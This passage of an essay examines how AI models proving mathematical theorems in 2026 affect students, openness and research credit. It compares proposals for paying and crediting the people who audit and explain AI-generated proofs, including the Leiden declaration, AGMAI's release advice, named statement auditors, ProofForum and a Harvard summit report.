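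Some established researchers have lost their stock of problems too. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, found that OpenAI claimed to have solved every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career. He had expected a few of them to be on the list, but "not all of them." Still, OpenAI's model failed to make progress on about ten of every eleven problems it tried, and Tao told his Caltech audience that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved. There will always be more problems, but a good one for a student has to be manageable and lead somewhere interesting, and finding one takes experience.

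Students can learn a lot from a problem that someone has already solved, as long as they don't look up the answer, and courses have always worked this way. But a doctoral thesis is supposed to contain something new, so the more immediate threat is to how universities assess students. Universities could give credit for a new explanation, but a student who wants an academic job would also need employers to value it.

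Direct evidence about learning comes from coursework. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard whom Bessis quoted, noticed that students did very well on homework but far worse on exams, and that fewer came to office hours. The Turkish trial with GPT-4 found a similar pattern under better-controlled conditions. Nobody has yet followed research students long enough to see whether those who train alongside AI become worse mathematicians.

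The loss could take a long time to reverse. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Jun-Yong Park (2026) described the trained ability to check, interpret and challenge mathematics as infrastructure that institutions build over generations. He argued that the United States was weakening the system that trains people to do this work just as AI was making them more necessary. Part of that damage comes from disruptions to federal funding, which would be a problem even if AI could not prove theorems.

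### Attention and secrecy

Reading an AI proof takes time away from other work. DeMillo and Lipton complained that mathematicians were having to act as unpaid moderators for a private company. But they said nobody was obliged to read the October papers, so the time lost depends partly on how many mathematicians choose to look. In May several people who knew little about the unit distance problem chose to study the solution, and seem to have found it worthwhile.

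People and AI systems also duplicate one another's work. Litt reported that three groups had found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/*e* conjecture almost simultaneously, and that at least two had used AI. An internal OpenAI model reproduced Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. A second solution can teach people something if it uses a different method, but a near-copy mostly shows that existing models can solve the problem.

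Litt also found that people were posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help one another. The decline began before AI could do research, as people moved to chat services, but he thought AI was largely responsible for the drop since the start of 2025. He looked for signs that people were using the spare time to answer older questions and found none. Some of these conversations have probably moved to private chats with AI, where other mathematicians can't learn from them.

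Secrecy may do more damage than distraction. Several colleagues told Litt they no longer discussed unfinished work, because a model might be able to complete it from a few key ideas. In a September post that Willison (2026) quoted, Tao wrote that even a rumour about someone's research could set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort". He feared mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, reversing centuries of open science. He also thought people were using up good problems in a "non-renewable fashion".

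Better explanations wouldn't solve this, because a mathematician who loses a race to an AI system loses the credit even if the resulting paper is readable, and so still has a reason to keep quiet. Litt and Tao's evidence is still anecdotal, but secrecy is harder to measure than a fall in questions on a website, because a person who hides a good idea leaves no public trace.

On 4 December, in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) objected that much of this discussion had become passive, because he thought that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators. Aaronson, who published the post, summarized its theme as people "imposing our will" about which mathematics is interesting. Calegari had made a related point about number theory, writing that solving every problem in the Langlands program would no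 more finish the subject than the periodic table finished chemistry.

### Sciences without proofs

The medallists expected other professions to face the same conflict between producing an answer and learning from the work. Francesco Maggi's *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (2026) extended the worry to all of science and technology. In the dark age Maggi describes, scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science suffers.

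The argument about incentives also applies to other sciences. Laboratories hire people who publish new findings, and a student who lets AI analyse the data may learn as little as one who lets it prove a lemma. The argument about abundance applies less well. Tao explained in his October lecture that companies had concentrated on mathematics because computers can check proofs, the work needs no experiments and there is plenty of good data. Biologists can't use Lean to verify a claim about cells. AI may therefore produce a glut of plausible hypotheses in biology long before it produces established facts in similar numbers.

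Unexplained answers can also be more useful outside pure mathematics. Bessis thought it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for containing plasma if that led to fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He wouldn't have said the same about the Riemann hypothesis, which he valued mainly for what people would learn from proving it.

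But people who use an empirical result without understanding it take a risk that mathematicians don't. A theorem holds wherever its conditions are met, whether or not anyone knows why. A drug that worked in a trial may fail in patients who differ from the participants in some way that nobody recorded, and doctors who know how the drug works are more likely to predict which patients those will be.

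## Proposals for paying, crediting and organizing the work of explanation

Distill's editors wore themselves out because they worked unpaid, had to judge articles they had helped to write, and couldn't promise authors that anyone would count an explanation as research. In 2026 mathematicians had far more to explain, and several groups proposed ways to get the work done. Some wanted AI companies to do more of it or pay for it, and others wanted universities to reward it.

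### What AI companies should do when they release a result

A working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In the group's view, only human authors are responsible for whether a paper's arguments are correct and adequate and whether its citations are complete. The group suggested that mathematical organizations might require a person to describe the central arguments when AI has found them. By August more than 3,360 people had signed the declaration, according to *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026).

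OpenAI answered the signers in its August release. It took responsibility for the correctness of its ten results, each of which had a Lean proof, but rejected the call to reserve authorship for humans. Lean proofs provide only part of what the working group wanted, because they don't include credit for earlier work or an explanation of the main idea.

In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. The next day, Woit (2026) proposed in *A Modest Proposal* that anyone who used AI agents to prove a theorem should have to report which agents, training data and prompts they had used, and when. He borrowed the rule from experimental science. It would let other mathematicians learn the method, settle who was first, and treat a result obtained with one prompt differently from one that required original human work.

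One commenter objected that nobody expects people to document how an idea came to them, and that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Woit replied that mathematicians needed the information to understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them, not for reproducibility. Another commenter thought mathematicians had no leverage over the companies.

After the 25 Fields medallists published their declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study hosts. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. The group has no power over any company's decisions.

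OpenAI said in a 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and got more than 600 replies. It published its advice eight days later in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

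AGMAI wanted a mathematician who fully understands a result to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody fully understands the result, the company should start the work itself by searching for related ideas to cite and prompting a model to write each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. AGMAI accepted that models might not do this very well, but thought companies still had to try. It also wanted companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time and cost.

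OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for its October release of 372 results. It followed some of the requests much more closely than others:

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released complete Lean proofs for about 42% |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
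| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised to improve this in future releases |
| Pay for people to understand the results | Pledged $5 million nine days later |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Continued, with another major result in December |

OpenAI released the results only a week after AGMAI published its advice. That left little time to rewrite more than 700 manuscripts, but it is a weaker excuse for the choice of repository.

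A stricter rule would hold back every result until somebody could explain it. Neither the Leiden working group nor AGMAI proposed this. AGMAI wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible and then take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand them. Under the stricter rule, at least one person would have been able to explain each October result. But people would have gone on trying to prove false conjectures while the counterexamples were kept secret, and the company would have had the results to itself for longer.

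Mathematicians also disagreed about who should do the explaining. OpenAI had offered to let Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, write the article about its Navier–Stokes proof. theHigherGeometer thought OpenAI's own employees should do it, and called turning more than 100 pages of AI output into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort". AGMAI wanted mathematicians outside the companies to lead the effort and the companies to support it. Outsiders would need someone to pay them, but they could choose what deserves attention, whereas salaried employees would have a reason to emphasize whatever made their model look impressive.

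### Disclosure and named auditors

Kallel and El Louadi, who had measured OpenAI's August files, proposed a disclosure list that overlaps with AGMAI's. They wanted companies to report

- which problems they attempted and abandoned, and how they chose them
- the total cost of computing, including failures
- how many hours people spent on formalizing proofs and reviewing statements
- who reviewed the statements, and with what qualifications
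- which definitions don't come from a standard library

Universities and journals need to know how many attempts fail, because they can't plan without a success rate. If a company tried another 1,100 problems of similar difficulty and succeeded at October's rate of about one in eleven, it would produce about 100 results. Auditing their statements, at 20 hours each, would take mathematicians about 2,000 hours.

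Kallel and El Louadi also wanted to make the statement audit a recognized job. Journals that accept formalized results would require an audit by a named expert and record who did it. The auditor would get credit, and pay "where institutions can manage it". Many probably couldn't, so the audit would often be another job for volunteers, though a much smaller one than editing a Distill article.

Readers could then see how much checking a result had received. Kallel and El Louadi suggested four levels:

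1. Lean has checked the proof.
2. The statement is also in a separate file, ready for an independent audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that the formal statement matches the original question.

They put OpenAI's August results at the second level. They thought the May disproof had in effect reached the fourth, because mathematicians had digested it and published their own version of it.

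The levels would have made the argument over Connes's conjecture easier to follow, since anyone could have seen that no named expert had audited the statement. But they measure only whether people know what a computer has proved. A theorem could reach the fourth level without anyone understanding its proof, if an expert published a careful comparison of the statement with the original question without reading the proof. The May result had much more than such a comparison, and a fifth level for proofs that someone has explained would show the difference.

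Journals have moved more slowly. By June many of them had guidelines on disclosing AI use, according to the Leiden working group. In late October Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, was still urging journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new arXiv paper in two subjects over five days in September to see how many authors disclosed their use of AI.

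Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check a paper, but it doesn't provide pay or credit for explaining one. No journal seems to have changed its rules in 2026 to require a named statement auditor or to treat explanations of AI proofs as research. arXiv's rule on review papers makes this kind of explanation harder to share, at least in computer science.

### Fifteen million dollars

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adjust to AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the total as funding and resources from the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of it may not be cash. OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI results. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges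 $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to anger among mathematicians.

theHigherGeometer worked out that $5 million was about $7,000 for each October paper, which might buy seven days of an expert consultant's time. At that rate, with eight-hour days, the pledge would pay for 40,000 hours. If all 372 results had Lean proofs, auditing their statements at 20 hours each would take 7,440 hours and cost about $930,000. Digesting them at 200 hours each would be much more expensive, and the whole $5 million would cover 200 of them, or a little over half.

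OpenAI's pledge is therefore large enough to make a real difference in explaining the October results, especially if the money goes to junior researchers, who cost less than consultants. But the pledge is small compared with what the company spends producing results. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI put more than $10 million into the Navier–Stokes problem alone. The companies have released several more major results since the pledge.

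AGMAI had advised that existing nonprofits, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself, decide which efforts to fund. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as examples of what the money could support. Working through the Simons Foundation fits AGMAI's advice and avoids the doubts about independence that Distill faced. A mathematician with a foundation grant can say that OpenAI's proof is badly written, or not worth explaining, without criticizing an employer.

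The funding has had little time to produce results. The Simons Foundation invited institutes to apply by 1 December for 2027 grants (*Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes*, 2026), so any staff they hire with the money will start well after the October release.

### Credit for making a proof readable

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, calls this work "humanization". In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) described a website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find and repair gaps, simplify the arguments or connect them with earlier work. People would receive different kinds of credit for generating a proof, checking it and making it understandable. He considers turning fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument "a real intellectual contribution".

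ProofForum would also keep a public record of what AI had already tried, including the failures, so that groups would be less likely to duplicate one another's work. Trombetti started by posting AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He hadn't checked every detail and hoped that someone who cared about the problems would.

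On ProofForum, a proof gains or loses credibility gradually as people examine it, so nobody has to reject an author they have helped, which was one of the burdens on Distill's editors. But ProofForum doesn't solve the shortage of readers. Checking a stranger's AI-generated proof is often less rewarding than checking a colleague's, since there may be no author who can answer questions. Trombetti's readers would work for credit alone, and the value of that credit would depend on whether employers recognized it.

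Employers would need a way to judge such work. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposed crediting only the part of a paper that standard AI tools could not reproduce, even if a person had done the rest by hand. A researcher might get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organizing a theory. Guo would apply the same test to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the prose.

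Explainers could do badly under this scheme. Guo says AI tools are good at reorganizing an exposition, filling in omitted steps and tidying notation. If a standard model could also have cut Trombetti's fifty pages to five, the person who did it would get little credit, although readers would benefit just as much. Guo does value simplifications and structural explanations, sometimes above solving someone else's problem, so a reworking like Tao's proof of Sendov's conjecture should still count. But models keep improving, so an explanation that was beyond them when someone wrote it might be routine by the time a hiring committee met, and the committee would need experts to tell the difference.

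Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October recommended valuing the expertise people gain from proving something independently, even when an AI result overlaps with it (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). They also wanted hiring and promotion committees to recognize people who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. Candidates might submit explanatory videos or a statement about how they communicate.

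Guo tries to isolate and reward what only a person could have contributed, whereas the Harvard group also rewards what the person learned and what readers gained. The Harvard approach suits explanation better, because an explainer who used AI for half the work has still learned the proof and can answer questions about it.

The Harvard group also proposed that a paper using a result cite whichever reference helps the reader most, which might be a later explanation instead of the first proof. The old worry that explainers could "steal" citations matters less when the discoverer is a company's model, although the mathematicians whose earlier ideas the model used still need credit.

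Another suggestion is for departments to accept, for now, research statements that omit future plans, so that applicants don't have to reveal ideas that someone with a powerful model might finish first.

Other mathematicians want similar changes. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) makes rethinking authorship and recognition one of its nine principles. The Harvard group urged departments to adopt what they could immediately, but conceded that many of its changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, who would have to read and compare more kinds of work. Most departments haven't had time to complete a round of hiring since then.

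### Large teams of people and AI

One person can't easily digest a 199-page proof. The Harvard CMSA report also recommends large collaborations, with shared resources, better ways to track progress and credit for everyone who takes part. Papers could list who did the investigation, validation, writing or editing, as papers in the laboratory sciences often do. If a team didn't clearly separate its roles, every member would have to understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it.

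Terence Tao's October challenge, in which AI would calculate and mathematicians would interpret, was a small example of how people and AI might divide the work. Shared Lean projects suggest that this division could work on a larger scale, because their contributors don't need to understand the whole proof.

That helps with verification but is a problem for digestion. Suppose 20 people divide the 200 hours of work needed to digest a proof, so that each spends 10 hours on one part. They then have 20 explanations, but possibly nobody understands how the parts fit together. If each person also spends half an hour on each of the other 19 parts, that adds 9.5 hours per person and brings the total to 390 hours. This is almost twice as long as one person would have needed, but 20 people now have some understanding of the whole proof.

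A large team therefore makes most sense for results that many people will need. It also needs a coordinator, and Distill's editors did that kind of work in their evenings. A paid coordinator could have given the volunteers who began rewriting OpenAI's papers in October more time for the mathematics.

### Who would still be a volunteer?

The proposals differ most in who would pay for an explainer's time.

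| Proposal | Who would do the work | Who would pay | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden declaration | Authors who use AI | Their employers | Authorship |
| AGMAI | Companies first, then outside mathematicians | AI companies, through nonprofits | Grants and conferences |
| Named auditor | Specialists who can read Lean | Institutions that can afford it | Named credit, perhaps pay |
| ProofForum | Anyone interested | No one in particular | A public record of their role |
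| Guo's scheme | Authors, with assessors to judge them | Their employers | Credit for what AI can't reproduce |
| Harvard summit | Mathematicians and students | Universities | Credit in hiring and promotion |

Only AGMAI's plan has attracted substantial money so far. However, Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members are unpaid volunteers, and that the Institute for Advanced Study helps with computing, legal questions and communications. With that help, nine volunteers can probably write occasional recommendations. They couldn't also supervise the explanation of hundreds of results, so they were sensible to leave the grants to others.

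Grants can pay people for the hours they spend explaining research, but they do less to earn them credit for it. A young mathematician could spend two years on a grant explaining AI proofs and then apply to a department that still counts only new theorems. Distill hoped that a respected journal would persuade such departments to value explanation. The Harvard group has a better chance because it is appealing directly to the people who make hiring decisions, but it has no more power than Distill had to make them agree.
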